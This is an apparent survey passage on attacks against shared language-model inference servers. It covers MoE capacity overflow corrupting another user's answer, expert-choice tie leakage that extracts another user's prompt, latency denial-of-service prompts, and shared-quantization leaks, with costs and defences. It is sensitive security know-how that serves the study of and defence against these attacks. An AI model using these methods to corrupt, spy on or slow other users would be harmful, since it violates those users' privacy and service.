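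Learning the batch size would help an attacker who needs to fill all the places around a victim's request. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could "potentially" infer the hardware, batch size or load from these variations, but they didn't test this. A literature search found no demonstration of inferring batch size or load. The scores do seem to contain information about batch size, since Zhang and colleagues had to match it to recognise the hardware. An attacker with the same hardware and model could record a prompt's logprobs at each batch size and look for a match in the service's replies. But if batches of 16, 32 and 64 all use the same order of addition, as the results of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty suggest, the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

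### Could rounding reveal another user's words?

The search also found no demonstration that an attacker can recover another user's words from these rounding differences alone. For a dense model, there is a good reason to doubt that it is possible. The neighbours' numbers never enter the sums for x, and can affect only the order of addition. If the kernels choose that order from the sizes of the tables alone, then

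f(x; b) = r(x, s(b))

where s(b) describes the number and lengths of the other entries and how the server has arranged them, and r is the rounded calculation. Suppose Bob writes either "My test was positive" or "My test was negative", and both have the same number of tokens. If nothing else in the batch changes, s(b) is the same for both messages. Alice's logits are then identical to the last bit, and no number of queries will show her which message Bob sent.

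The argument is weaker for MoE models. Their routers choose experts based on each token's content, so Bob's words affect how many rows each expert processes. This could change the order in which numbers are added for Alice's tokens, even if no expert has a capacity limit. Alice would still learn little about Bob's message. If Bob's possible messages lead to only eight different results for Alice, one result gives her at most three bits, whereas identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take about 17.

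The rounding attack by Chen and Gong avoids this problem because it targets the logits of the attacker's own request, where the attacker can add chosen biases. An attacker can't add biases to a neighbour's logits. Sending extra requests might flip a nearly tied token in the neighbour's answer, but the attacker couldn't easily choose which token changes or what replaces it.

On some servers, one user's request can affect another's output much more strongly, because it changes the computation itself and not only the order of additions. If a mixture-of-experts model limits each expert's capacity, one user's tokens can fill an expert, and the expert then skips another user's token. If requests share a quantization scale, a large value in one request can change how coarsely the server rounds values in all the others. Foerster and colleagues used this effect to recover another user's tokens.

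## Can an attacker corrupt another user's answer?

An attacker can corrupt another user's answer in the laboratory. Hayes and colleagues made the open model Mixtral-8×7B answer "1" instead of "2" to the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" by changing only the other requests in the batch. They had to give Mixtral a capacity limit that it doesn't normally have, write all seven other requests and read the scores for the victim's answer. The attack would fail on many current language models because they don't drop tokens. An attacker can still slow down responses to other users of these models without reading any scores.

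### How one request pushes out another

The attack works by filling experts to capacity. Each expert can take k · C · B · T / n tokens, rounded to a whole number, where B is the number of requests in the batch, T is the number of tokens per request, n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts per token and C is a slack factor. Hayes and colleagues study first-come routing, which they call the vanilla strategy. The server goes through the batch in order and sends each token to its top-ranked expert until that expert is full.

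Suppose a batch contains two requests of two tokens each, and the model has two experts, uses one per token and has a slack factor of 1. Each expert then has room for 1 · 1 · 2 · 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. If all four tokens prefer expert 1 and the attacker's request comes first, the victim gets nothing from the expert:

| Token, in batch order | Places already taken in expert 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first | 0 | Processed |
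| Attacker's second | 1 | Processed |
| Victim's first | 2 | Dropped |
| Victim's second | 2 | Dropped |

Expert 2 still has two free places. Some servers would send the victim's tokens there, but Hayes and colleagues dropped them in their tests.

To see what a dropped token loses, take a model that uses two experts per token. An MoE layer turns the token's vector h into

h + g₁ · e₁(h) + g₂ · e₂(h)

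where e₁ and e₂ are the outputs of the two experts and g₁ and g₂ the router's weights. Suppose h is (1, 2) and the two weighted contributions are (0.5, −1) and (0.2, 0.3). The result is normally (1.7, 1.3), but if the first expert is full, it is (1.2, 2.3). The later layers then start from a different vector and may choose different experts as well.

The end of the batch is the worst place for a victim, but the beginning isn't completely safe. When each token is sent to two experts, the server assigns every token's first choice before any second choices. Suppose the victim's two tokens come first and fill expert 1, and the attacker's two tokens, whose first choice is expert 2, then fill that one. If the victim's tokens have expert 2 as their second choice, it is already full by the time the server assigns second choices.

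### Whose scores guide the attack

In the test by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker can share a batch with the target every time and writes every entry except the target input, which is always last. The attacker doesn't need the weights, but the model must have a capacity limit and use first-come routing.

The attacker also sees the logits for the target input. As in the attacks on classifiers, the loss is the margin between the model's normal answer and the highest-scoring alternative, and the attacker lowers it by random search. Here, though, the search changes only the neighbouring requests.

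An ordinary customer couldn't calculate this loss without seeing the victim's scores. But an attacker who knows the wording of the target input can put a copy of it last in a batch made up entirely of their own inputs, run the whole search on the copy's scores, and save the finished inputs until the real request arrives.

The top two logprobs are enough for this search. Even a service that returns only the emitted token's logprob would show whether "2" was becoming less likely.

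The search would also be cheap. A thousand trials of eight 12-token requests use 96,000 input tokens, which cost about ten cents at $1 per million. The attacker would find it much harder to get the right eight requests into one batch, in the right order, a thousand times.

### The test on Mixtral

Hayes and colleagues ran Mixtral with batches of eight 12-token requests, or 96 tokens per batch. They added first-come routing and a capacity of 38 tokens per expert, and checked that this alone didn't change the answer to "1+1=". They warn that such a low capacity would almost certainly worsen the model's answers to longer texts.

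The model gave its answer, "2", a probability of only 25.9%, probably because this version of Mixtral had not been trained to follow instructions and the prompt contained no worked examples. When the search began, the next most likely token was "1", with about 20%. The attacker's seven requests started as random tokens. In each of 1,000 rounds, the search replaced five tokens in each request, or 35 of the attacker's 84 tokens in total, and kept the change if the loss fell.

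At the start, 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's went to the second expert, filling it exactly. By round 60, the search had found inputs that sent 38 of the attacker's tokens there, so the server dropped the victim's token. The loss of that token and the changes it caused in later layers made "1" the most likely answer.

The result shows that one user's request can change another's answer through the experts alone. But the conditions favoured the attack, since a single extra token could push out the victim's. The model's answer was also easy to change, because probabilities of 25.9% and 20% put the two logits only about 0.26 apart. With probabilities of 95% for "2" and 5% for "1", the gap would have been 2.9, about 11 times as large. Hayes and colleagues did not test models trained to follow instructions, which often answer such simple questions more confidently.

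The attacker also didn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. The loss rewards any token that overtakes "2", and "1" was the closest. An attacker who wanted a particular false answer would need a different loss, and the search would probably be harder if that answer started far behind "2".

In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues tried to block a chosen expert instead of changing the answer. They set each expert's capacity to 20 tokens and targeted the third expert in the first MoE layer, which initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. Within 28 rounds, the search found inputs that made the server drop all six. This version needs white-box access while the attacker prepares the inputs, because no service reports which expert handled which token. The low capacity also helped, because it forced the server to drop at least 32 assignments even without an attack. With two experts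 per token, the 96 tokens needed 192 places, but eight experts with 20 places each offered only 160.

### Where the attack fails

Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on "1+1=" with six capacities. The number of tokens in the table follows from the share of the batch that each expert could process:

| Share of the batch | Tokens per expert | Slack factor C | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
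| 20% | 19 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 40% | 38 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 50% | 48 | 2.0 | No |
| 60% | 58 | 2.4 | No |
| 80% | 77 | 3.2 | No |
| 100% | 96 | 4.0 | No |

An expert receives 24 tokens on average. To fill an expert that has room for 38 tokens, the attacker has to send it 45% of their own tokens. If it has room for 48, they have to send 57%. Random search reached 45% but not 57%.

The attack is impossible when each expert has room for all 96 tokens, because no expert can overflow. The other failures, at the capacities in between, show only that random search didn't succeed against one prompt. Hayes and colleagues expect random search to be extremely inefficient, and suggest that model owners use gradients to find out how bad the worst case is.

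The attack failed when the target came first in the batch instead of last. The attacker could then affect only the target's second choices, which wasn't enough to change the answer.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the finished inputs worked on other sums, because a real attacker can't expect to meet the same prompt every time. For "4+4=", the answer changed from "8" to "4". For "2+2=", the answer stayed the same, although the probability of "4" fell by 1.5%. Prompts of the same type probably use similar experts, so an attacker might be able to disrupt arithmetic or translation in general. Hayes and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal. They also didn't compare the results with those from a batch of random neighbours, which might have lowered the probabilities too.

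They then tried several defences, and the attack failed against each of them:

- Removing the capacity limit stops the attack completely. The unmodified Mixtral was not vulnerable.
- A larger slack factor makes experts harder to fill. The attack relies on experts that are close to full already.
- A random batch order takes away the attacker's control over the target's position. In a batch of eight, the target would be last only one time in eight. The loss would also jump between trials for reasons that have nothing to do with the attacker's edits.
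- Choosing experts at random, with probabilities given by the router's weights, makes it hard to know which expert to block. Normally the same token in the same text always prefers the same experts, so the attacker can find out by trial which ones matter.

Only removing the limit guarantees protection. The other three defenses stopped one inefficient search, and a better one might get past them. Hayes and colleagues also suggest running a sensitive request twice in different batch orders, since a large difference between the outputs would be a warning sign.

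Hayes and colleagues presented the attack at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 as a proof of concept in a toy setting. They consider it unclear whether such attacks are a practical risk to deployed models. They say many MoE models are trained and deployed with first-come routing and limited capacity, but this is less true of language models today.

### Do current models drop tokens?

Capacity limits are mainly a feature of training, but some early open models kept them when answering users. *OpenMoE* (2024), which describes one such model family, reports that tokens late in a text were more likely to be dropped because earlier ones had filled the experts. For example, if a text starts with many line breaks, they can fill the expert that specialises in line breaks, and later tokens that need this expert are dropped. Instructions from users made the problem worse, because the router was trained on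 few texts of this kind. Such a model could therefore drop a user's tokens even without an attacker.

DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, drops no tokens in training or in use, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). During training, the developers add a small bias to each expert's routing score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. When the model is in use, separate measures balance the load, such as keeping extra copies of busy experts (He, Cai and colleagues, *Capacity-Aware Inference*, 2025). An attacker could make an expert busy, but the model would still process the victim's tokens.

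He et al. say that existing MoE models often drop no tokens when answering users. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang et al. (2026) likewise say that expert load has no explicit limits at this stage. They ran 13 open models, including versions of Mixtral, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Llama 4, on vLLM. When too many tokens went to one processor, it fell behind, which suggests that vLLM processed the excess tokens instead of dropping them.

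A fixed capacity doesn't always lead to dropped tokens either. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) presents a system for running MoE models on Apple computers, whose hardware needs fixed-size tables. The system gives each expert a fixed number of token slots and fills the unused ones with padding, which makes up 32% to 38% of all tokens. Its speed does not come from dropping tokens. Image models are more exposed because, according to *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they typically still limit each expert and discard the excess.

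| Model or system | Drops tokens in use? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE | Yes, once an expert is full | *OpenMoE*, 2024 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, default version | No | Hayes and colleagues, 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024 |
| MoE language models in general | Often not | He and colleagues, 2025 |
| MoE image models | Typically yes | Zou and colleagues, 2026 |

This evidence comes from research papers and developers' reports on open models. It can't rule out a capacity limit in a closed commercial service, and an outsider would have trouble detecting one.

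Operators also have a reason to bring the limits back. In the open model OLMoE, He and colleagues found experts that received more than seven times the average number of tokens, and the others had to wait for them. When they capped each expert's load and dropped the excess tokens, the MoE layers ran 30% faster and the model's test results fell by only 0.9%.

The effect on answers depends largely on which tokens the server drops. He and colleagues compared several rules on eight standard tests, on which the model averaged 64.0 points without a limit. With a limit of 1.5 times the average load, the model averaged 55.1 when the server dropped the latest tokens in the batch and 63.1 when it dropped those with the lowest router scores. Citing Hayes and colleagues, they call dropping the latest tokens unstable because a different batch order can change which tokens the server drops.

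Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens removes the attacker's advantage from coming first, but it doesn't isolate users from one another. If an expert has room for two tokens, and the attacker's two tokens score 0.7 and 0.8 while the victim's scores 0.6, the victim's token is dropped wherever it is in the batch. He et al. apply the limit separately on each device, so the attacker's tokens would have to be on the same device as the victim's. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit their method.

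### Slowing other users down

Without a capacity limit, an attacker can't make the server skip another user's tokens, but can make that user wait. Large MoE models are often spread over several GPUs, each holding some of the experts. At every MoE layer, all GPUs have to wait for the slowest one.

Suppose Mixtral runs on eight GPUs with one expert on each. Every token uses two experts, so if the load is even, each GPU processes a quarter of the tokens. If all tokens choose the same two experts, two GPUs process every token and six do nothing. The busy GPUs then have four times their normal work. Huang and colleagues give this worst case as

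imbalance = min(k, E) / (k / M)

where k is the number of experts per token, E the number of experts on each GPU and M the number of GPUs. Here it is 1 / (2 / 8) = 4.

Their attack, RepetitionCurse, uses prompts that make the router choose nearly the same experts for every token. The attacker needs no scores and no knowledge of the model. Huang and colleagues measured how much longer users waited for the first token of a reply on eight GPUs:

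| Model | Half of the batch from the attacker | Whole batch from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 61% longer | 148% longer |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% longer | 91% longer |
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 10% longer | 28% longer |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% longer | 22% longer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% longer | 22% longer |

Huang and colleagues report that latency increased by 20% to 148% across the 13 models, but these figures are for batches that contain only the attacker's requests. Users who shared a batch with the attacker waited 7% to 65% longer, because they had to wait for the whole batch to finish. Spreading a model over more GPUs makes it more vulnerable. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 GPUs, the increases were 53% and 115%.

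The attacker can't choose which experts become busy, and doesn't know which GPU holds them. If Mixtral runs on two GPUs and the two overloaded experts are on different ones, the work is still evenly divided and there is no delay. Operators can therefore spread the experts that such prompts overload over different GPUs, but in simulations this didn't help models that use only one expert per token.

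Huang and colleagues also sent their prompts to commercial services for eight models. Depending on the model, the first token took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive as with normal prompts of the same length. But they timed only their own requests, and sent them about a minute apart to avoid disrupting the services. The test shows that such prompts are slow on real services, but it doesn't show whether they delay other customers.

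A capacity limit would reduce these delays. If no expert could take more than 1.5 times the average load, the busiest GPU in the Mixtral example would have at most 1.5 times its normal work instead of four times. But the server would then have to drop the excess tokens or send them elsewhere, and some of them could belong to other users. An operator who sets a strict limit to protect response times may therefore let an attacker corrupt other users' answers.

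Attackers can also cause delays on dense models by using up the server's memory. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first tested an older idea, making the model write extremely long replies. Even when the attacker sent 50% to 75% of the requests, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens took about 7% longer. The delays were small because, with continuous batching, a long reply occupies only one place in the batch.

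The protection ends when the KV cache is full. vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first one in the queue needs more memory than is free, all the others wait behind it, including small ones that would fit. The server may also evict requests that are already running and later repeat part of their work. Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that keeps the server in this state. They compared it with ExtendAttack, an existing method that only produces long replies, and measured the average time other users waited for a first token:

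| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

The attacks cost less than a dollar per run at typical token prices. They also slowed later tokens, from 35 to 194 milliseconds each on Qwen3-8B with ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks based only on long replies are largely ineffective, but the table doesn't fully support this. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused longer delays than Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts, presumably because enough long replies also fill the memory.

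Fill and Squeeze doesn't require scores. The attacker estimates how full the server's memory is from the delays between tokens in their own replies, after practising on a similar machine. The victim doesn't have to be in the same batch, since all users of a server share its memory.

The figures in the table come from small models on a single GPU with vLLM's default settings, which set no memory quota for individual customers. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over eight GPUs without strengthening the attack, the extra memory neutralised it. They say a commercial provider could also weaken the attack by limiting the memory each customer can use, capping the length of replies or letting small requests pass a blocked one. A memory quota has to cover all of a customer's accounts together, because an attacker can open several.

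## Can expert routing reveal another user's prompt?

Expert routing can reveal another user's prompt if each expert picks its tokens from several users' requests at once. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words this way, letter by letter, from the first two layers of Mixtral. They ran their own copy of the model, replaced its routing rule and put each secret word into hundreds of batches with their own requests. The computation grows so quickly with the number of layers that they consider the attack infeasible against real systems for now. The attack also requires a routing rule that language models rarely use across different users' requests.

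### When experts choose their tokens

In the attack on "1+1=", tokens chose their experts and the server filled the places in batch order. Expert-choice routing works the other way round. The router scores every token for every expert, and each expert takes the K tokens with the highest scores in the whole batch. In the notation of Yona and colleagues,

K = B · L · γ / N

This is the capacity formula from the earlier sections. Here L is the length of the longest request, N is the number of experts, and γ, the average number of experts per token, replaces k · C. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 160 tokens. Several experts may choose the same token, and a token that no expert chooses skips the layer's experts.

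Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced the rule in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* to keep all experts equally busy. Each expert chooses exactly K tokens to process. In their tests, a model with this rule reached the same quality as one with an older rule in less than half as many training steps.

The position of a request in the batch normally doesn't affect routing here, because experts select tokens by score. It matters only if two tokens have exactly the same score and there is room for just one of them. In the software that Yona and colleagues used, the tie goes to the token that comes first in the batch.

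### What a tie gives away

Suppose the victim has sent "cat" and the attacker already knows that it starts with "ca". The attacker sends a request, the probe, which consists of "ca" and a guess for the third letter. A token's score depends on the token and the text before it in the same request, but not on the text after it. If the guess is "t", the probe's third token and the text before it match the victim's, so both tokens get the same score.

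Now suppose that an expert has room for four tokens and that three of the attacker's other tokens, with scores above 0.9, have taken the first three places. The victim's "t" scores 0.40, and apart from the guess all other tokens score less than 0.20. The attacker sends the batch twice, once with the probe before the victim's message and once with the probe after it:

| Guess | Score of the guess | Score of the victim's "t" | Probe first | Victim first |
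|---|---|---|---|---|
| "r" | 0.55 | 0.40 | Expert takes the guess | Expert takes the guess |
| "b" | 0.25 | 0.40 | Expert drops the guess | Expert drops the guess |
| "t" | 0.40 | 0.40 | Expert takes the guess | Expert drops the guess |

Only the correct guess gives different results in the two orders. (Yona and colleagues print a similar table with the outcomes under the heading "Target token", meaning the victim's. They fit the guess instead, and the paper's algorithm also checks the guess.)

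The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's output. The guessed token and the victim's token compete for one place, so whether the expert drops the guess shows what happened to the victim's token. If the guess is dropped, the expert's contribution is missing from the probe's calculation, which changes the logits that the service returns to the attacker. The attack by Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, required the scores for the victim's answer or a copy of the victim's request.

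### How the attacker fills the batch

The tie is useful only if it is for an expert's last free place. The attacker arranges this with two more kinds of request.

Blocking sequences fill the places above the tie. They contain tokens that the router scores at 0.85 or higher for the chosen expert. The attacker finds them by generating random pieces of text, running them through a local copy of the model and keeping the pieces that contain such a token. The number of blocking tokens determines how many places are left.

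The padding sequence is a long, arbitrary request that increases each expert's capacity. Capacity depends on the longest request in the batch, so 32 requests of five tokens would give each expert 20 places, while adding a single padding sequence of 40 tokens raises this to 160. Without the padding, the experts might drop the victim's tokens before the attacker starts blocking. The padding also makes ties predictable on GPUs, where the sorting routine kept equal entries in their original order for lists of more than 32 entries but shuffled them in shorter lists. On CPUs, the order was unpredictable at both list lengths that Yona and colleagues show.

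In the tests, a batch of 32 contained the victim's message, the probe, the padding sequence and 29 blocking sequences. Each expert had 160 places, so each blocking sequence needed five or six blocking tokens.

The rest of the victim's message makes the arrangement harder. Suppose the message is "cats" and the "s" scores 0.60 for the chosen expert. The "s" takes the last place, the expert drops both copies of "t" in either order, and the correct guess looks wrong. The attacker has to repeat the test with one fewer blocking token. Since the attacker doesn't know what follows the "t", they have to try the guess at every position that the remaining letters could push it to.

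### Checking a guess or extracting the text

The work required depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker can check a complete candidate message with two queries, in what Yona and colleagues call the oracle attack. The probe contains the whole candidate, and the attacker tests only its last token. That token's score depends on all the text before it, so a tie confirms the entire message. If the candidate is right, the attacker knows every other token in the batch, and so can calculate in advance where the tie should fall.

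This could be useful against short or standardised messages. If a victim has sent one of 1,000 known messages, the attacker can identify it with at most 2,000 queries. But each query must again include the victim's message.

Extracting an unknown message is a longer process, called the leakage attack:

1. The attacker starts with an empty prefix and guesses the first token and its position in the chosen expert's ranking.
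2. The attacker builds a batch for this guess, with the right number of blocking tokens.
3. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the probe and the victim's message in opposite orders.
4. The attacker works out from the probe's logits which experts processed the guess in each case.
5. If the chosen expert took the guess when the probe came first and dropped it when the victim came first, the guess is right. The attacker adds it to the prefix and moves on to the next token. Otherwise they try another position or another guess.

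For a vocabulary of V tokens and a message of M tokens, there are V guesses and about M positions for each of the M tokens, or about V · M² combinations. The algorithm also assumes that the attacker knows the length of the victim's message, the batch size and the capacity factor γ.

Step 4 is necessary because the probe's logits can change for other reasons. Swapping two requests may cause small rounding differences. The probe repeats the known prefix as well as the guess, so there may be a second tie at the edge of another expert. The unknown part of the victim's message can also push prefix tokens out of an expert. In a model with one MoE layer, a dropped token would affect the logits directly. With several layers, attention in the second layer mixes the effects of everything the first layer dropped.

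The attacker therefore needs to know the guess's routing path, meaning which experts processed it in each layer. To find it, they use a local copy of the model in which they can switch experts off for this token. They run the copy once for every possible path and look for the path whose logits most closely match those from the service.

### The test on two layers of Mixtral

Yona and colleagues kept only the first two blocks of Mixtral-8×7B and switched its routing to expert choice. The victim's messages were the 1,000 most common English words, split into single letters. The attacker chose its guesses from 27 characters, the lowercase letters and the space.

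The attack recovered 996 of the words completely and 4,833 of their 4,838 letters. Of the five letters it missed, one was in a four-letter word and four were in nine-letter words. These results combine attempts on all eight experts of the first MoE layer, using six padding lengths. No single expert gave a success rate above 99%. The best padding length was 40 tokens. Longer padding gives the victim's tokens more room, but it also requires more blocking tokens, and the text around those tokens starts to interfere with the victim's.

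Extracting each letter took up to about 100 queries to the target model on average. An average word has just under five letters, so the same secret word had to appear in several hundred batches.

The researchers also made ties more likely by rounding scores to five digits. Two copies of the same token can get slightly different scores because of rounding errors in earlier steps, and a difference in the last digit is enough to break a tie. Rounding 0.4000012 and 0.4000009 to five digits turns both into 0.40000. It can also create false ties between different tokens whose scores are close.

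The paper is inconsistent about which values the researchers rounded. The main text says they rounded the router weights, but a table in the appendix says they rounded attention outputs, which come from an earlier step. The published code rounds the router's probabilities just before the experts choose tokens. It calls these probabilities "routing_weights", so they are probably what the main text means by router weights. A comment in the code describes the rounding as a simplifying assumption. The paper reports no success rate without rounding, so it doesn't show how often exact ties would occur on an unmodified server.

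The test therefore shows that the mechanism works, but it is only weak evidence of how well the attack would do against a working chatbot. Two blocks of a 32-block model can't write sensible text, and Mixtral's developers didn't train it to have experts choose tokens. Guessing one of 27 letters is also much easier than guessing one of the 32,000 tokens in Mixtral's vocabulary.

### What it would cost on a full model

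The two versions of the attack differ enormously in cost:

| Goal | Queries to the service | Runs of the local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Check one complete message | 2 | 2 |
| Extract a message of M tokens | In the order of V · M² | In the order of 2^(DN) · V · M² |

D is the number of layers and N is the number of experts in each layer. For a five-letter word and an alphabet of 27 characters, V · M² is 675 combinations. If every combination needs two queries, the worst case is 1,350 queries, or 270 per letter, which is consistent with the measured average of about 100 per letter. For a 100-token prompt and the full vocabulary, V · M² is 320 million combinations, which would need 640 million queries. At ten queries a second, the attack would take about two years, and the victim's prompt would have to be in every batch.

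The local computation is an even bigger obstacle. Under expert choice, each expert in each layer processes or skips the token independently of the others, so a layer with eight experts allows 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Two layers allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths, which a computer can test. The full Mixtral has 32 layers and 2²⁵⁶ paths, or about 10⁷⁷. At a billion paths per second, testing them all for a single guess would take more than 10⁶⁰ years.

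Yona and colleagues used two shortcuts even with two layers. If the logits from the two queries were almost the same, they rejected the guess without looking up any paths. Otherwise, they estimated the most likely path and tested only those that differed from it in at most four of the 16 choices, which leaves 2,517 paths. For 32 layers, the same limit would leave about 178 million paths, which is still a lot for one guess but far fewer than 10⁷⁷. However, a token that an early layer drops reaches every later layer with a different vector, so its true path could easily differ from the estimate in more than four of the 256 choices. The researchers don't claim that the shortcuts would let the attack scale to deeper models.

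The oracle attack avoids this problem because the attacker can predict the path. The number of layers therefore matters much less for an attacker with a short list of candidates, at least in theory. The success rates above are all for extraction.

### Is this a black-box attack?

The attacker gets only the probe's logits from the service, but the attack isn't black-box in the sense used so far. Yona and colleagues assume white-box access because their method needs the local copy of the model.

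They believe that a black-box version is feasible and that an attacker could find blocking tokens and identify routing paths through queries alone, though less efficiently. They didn't test this, and it remains undemonstrated. It would presumably require many batches containing only the attacker's inputs, since the attacker would have to infer which tokens each expert prefers from changes in logits.

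The paper describes the attacker's capabilities, including control over the batch, as unrealistic. It suggests that later work might use timing or server features to influence which requests share a batch.

### Untested improvements and defences

The researchers propose several ways to reduce the number of queries the attack needs. A language model could suggest likely next tokens, so the attacker wouldn't have to go through the vocabulary in order. A binary search could find the right position in an expert's ranking. If the correct token were always among ten suggestions and the search took seven steps instead of 100, a prompt of 100 tokens would need about 14,000 queries instead of 640 million.

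Wrong guesses could also narrow the search. In the example, the expert takes "r" in both orders and drops "b" in both, so the victim's letter must score between 0.25 and 0.55. Such comparisons could rule out many tokens at once. In the ideal case, 15 of them could identify one token out of 32,000. This version of the attack might also work without exact ties, which would make the rounding unnecessary.

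Another proposal is to train a model to recognise a routing path from the logits. A further option is to target the last MoE layer instead of the first, since no later attention step would mix the effects of different tokens. But the victim's token and the guess would tie there only if all the earlier layers had processed them alike, and the attacker would need a way to ensure that.

As a defence, Yona and colleagues mainly recommend preventing tokens from different users from affecting one another. They also suggest adding randomness to the batch order, expert capacity, input or routing, because the attack depends on arranging the batch precisely.

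Shuffling the batch would probably be a weak defence on its own. The probe would come first about half the time, so its logits would switch between two results if the guess was correct and stay the same if it was wrong. An attacker with a correct guess would have a 99.8% chance of seeing both results in ten queries, provided that shuffling changed nothing else. The attack would then need perhaps five times as many queries. Random changes in capacity would hinder the attack more, because they would move the last free place away from the tie. Hayes and colleagues stopped their own attack by shuffling the batch, but that attack relied on the victim being last.

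A literature search found no published test of these improvements or defences against this attack, and no version of it on a complete model. Later research has taken other approaches. Küchler and colleagues, who call the leak inefficient, plant a mechanism in a model's architecture so that a request containing a trigger phrase can receive another user's output without any guessing.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reports that a record of which experts processed each token reveals nearly as much as the text. It does not cover how an attacker would obtain such a record, and it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. *MoEcho* (2025) attacks users' privacy in MoE models through side channels, which are unintended traces of a computation. Both attacks differ from competing with the victim for a place in an expert.

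These findings are still relevant to Yona and colleagues' suspicion that other routing rules also leak. Under first-come routing with a capacity limit, an attacker whose tokens come after the victim's could find out whether an expert still has room, and therefore roughly how many of the victim's tokens it had taken. That count is much less informative than a record for each token, and nobody appears to have recovered text from it.

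### Do text generators let experts choose between users?

Expert choice is a basic problem for text generation because the server has to compare a token with all the others, including later ones in the same text, to decide whether it is among an expert's top K. Those later tokens are available during training but don't exist yet when the model writes an answer. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that the model learns in training to rely on information it won't have when generating text.

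*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) shows experimentally that expert routing can leak information between tokens. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model and varied the size of the chunks from which experts selected tokens. With chunks of 512 tokens, the model's prediction error fell abnormally low. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the tokens so that a chunk no longer contained the continuation of the same passage. The model had evidently been using the experts' selections as information about the words it was supposed to predict. The attack on users also relies on the fact that an expert's selection of one token contains information about the others.

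Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their method might not be directly suitable for text generation. They proposed putting tokens from the same text into separate groups and letting the experts choose within each group. Each token would then compete with tokens from other texts rather than with later tokens from its own. On a shared server, those other texts could belong to other users, as the attack requires.

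Developers can also use routing methods in which one user's tokens don't affect how another's are routed. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), the model learns to predict from a token alone whether it would have been among the top K, and uses this prediction to route tokens when generating text. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert a fixed threshold, based on the scores tokens received for it in training. An expert with a threshold of 0.6 takes every token that scores more than 0.6, whatever else is in the batch, so there is no last free place for the attack to exploit.

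This change seems to do little harm to quality. In a test on a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.620 with thresholds and 2.621 with expert choice, compared with 2.687 when tokens chose their experts. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained with expert choice on large batches can switch to thresholds afterwards without retraining. However, they set a capacity limit in their experiments to avoid running out of memory. On a server with such a limit, users' tokens could compete again whenever an expert was full.

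Choosing across users also has little to offer in return for the risk. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, further trained the open model OLMoE with different rules and compared the average scores on five tests. One of the rules, BatchTopK, shares out a common budget of experts among all tokens in the batch, so it mixes users in a similar way to expert choice:

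| Average experts per token | Fixed number for each token | Shared across the batch | Shared within each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Sharing across the batch was clearly better than a fixed number only with two experts per token, and sharing within each text was better in all three cases. Wen and colleagues also warn that choosing experts across users' inputs could leak information. They call the fixed number per token the de facto standard in modern language models. With this rule and no capacity limit, tokens don't compete for experts.

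Küchler et al. nevertheless write that some widely used MoE architectures already break the isolation between users, citing the attacks by Hayes et al. and Yona et al. Neither attack shows this for Mixtral as released, because one group added a capacity limit and the other replaced the router. There is a public implementation of expert choice, and a company could use it in a service without saying so. But the literature search found no deployed text generator known to let experts choose between different users' tokens.

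## Can shared quantization reveal another user's text?

When a server rounds several users' values with one common scale, each user's logits depend slightly on the others' requests. Foerster and colleagues call this leak Quantamination. In tests on small models, they recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in another request by reading one logprob from the attacker's request at each step. These tests used batches of two, and the victim's text had no prompt in front of it. Many servers avoid the leak because they use a separate scale for each token.

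The preprint appeared in April 2026. The 2026 listing of the machine-learning conference ICML includes the work by Foerster and colleagues but doesn't show whether it was a main-conference or workshop paper.

### One scale for the whole batch

Quantization stores numbers in a coarser format to save memory and time. A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so developers can quantize them in advance. But its activations, the values it computes for each token, depend on the text. With static quantization, the server rounds activations using a scale that developers measured beforehand on sample texts. With dynamic quantization, the server calculates a new scale in every pass, which takes more computation but is usually more accurate.

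An 8-bit whole number (INT8) has 256 possible values, so there are 255 steps between the smallest and the largest:

scale = (max − min) / 255

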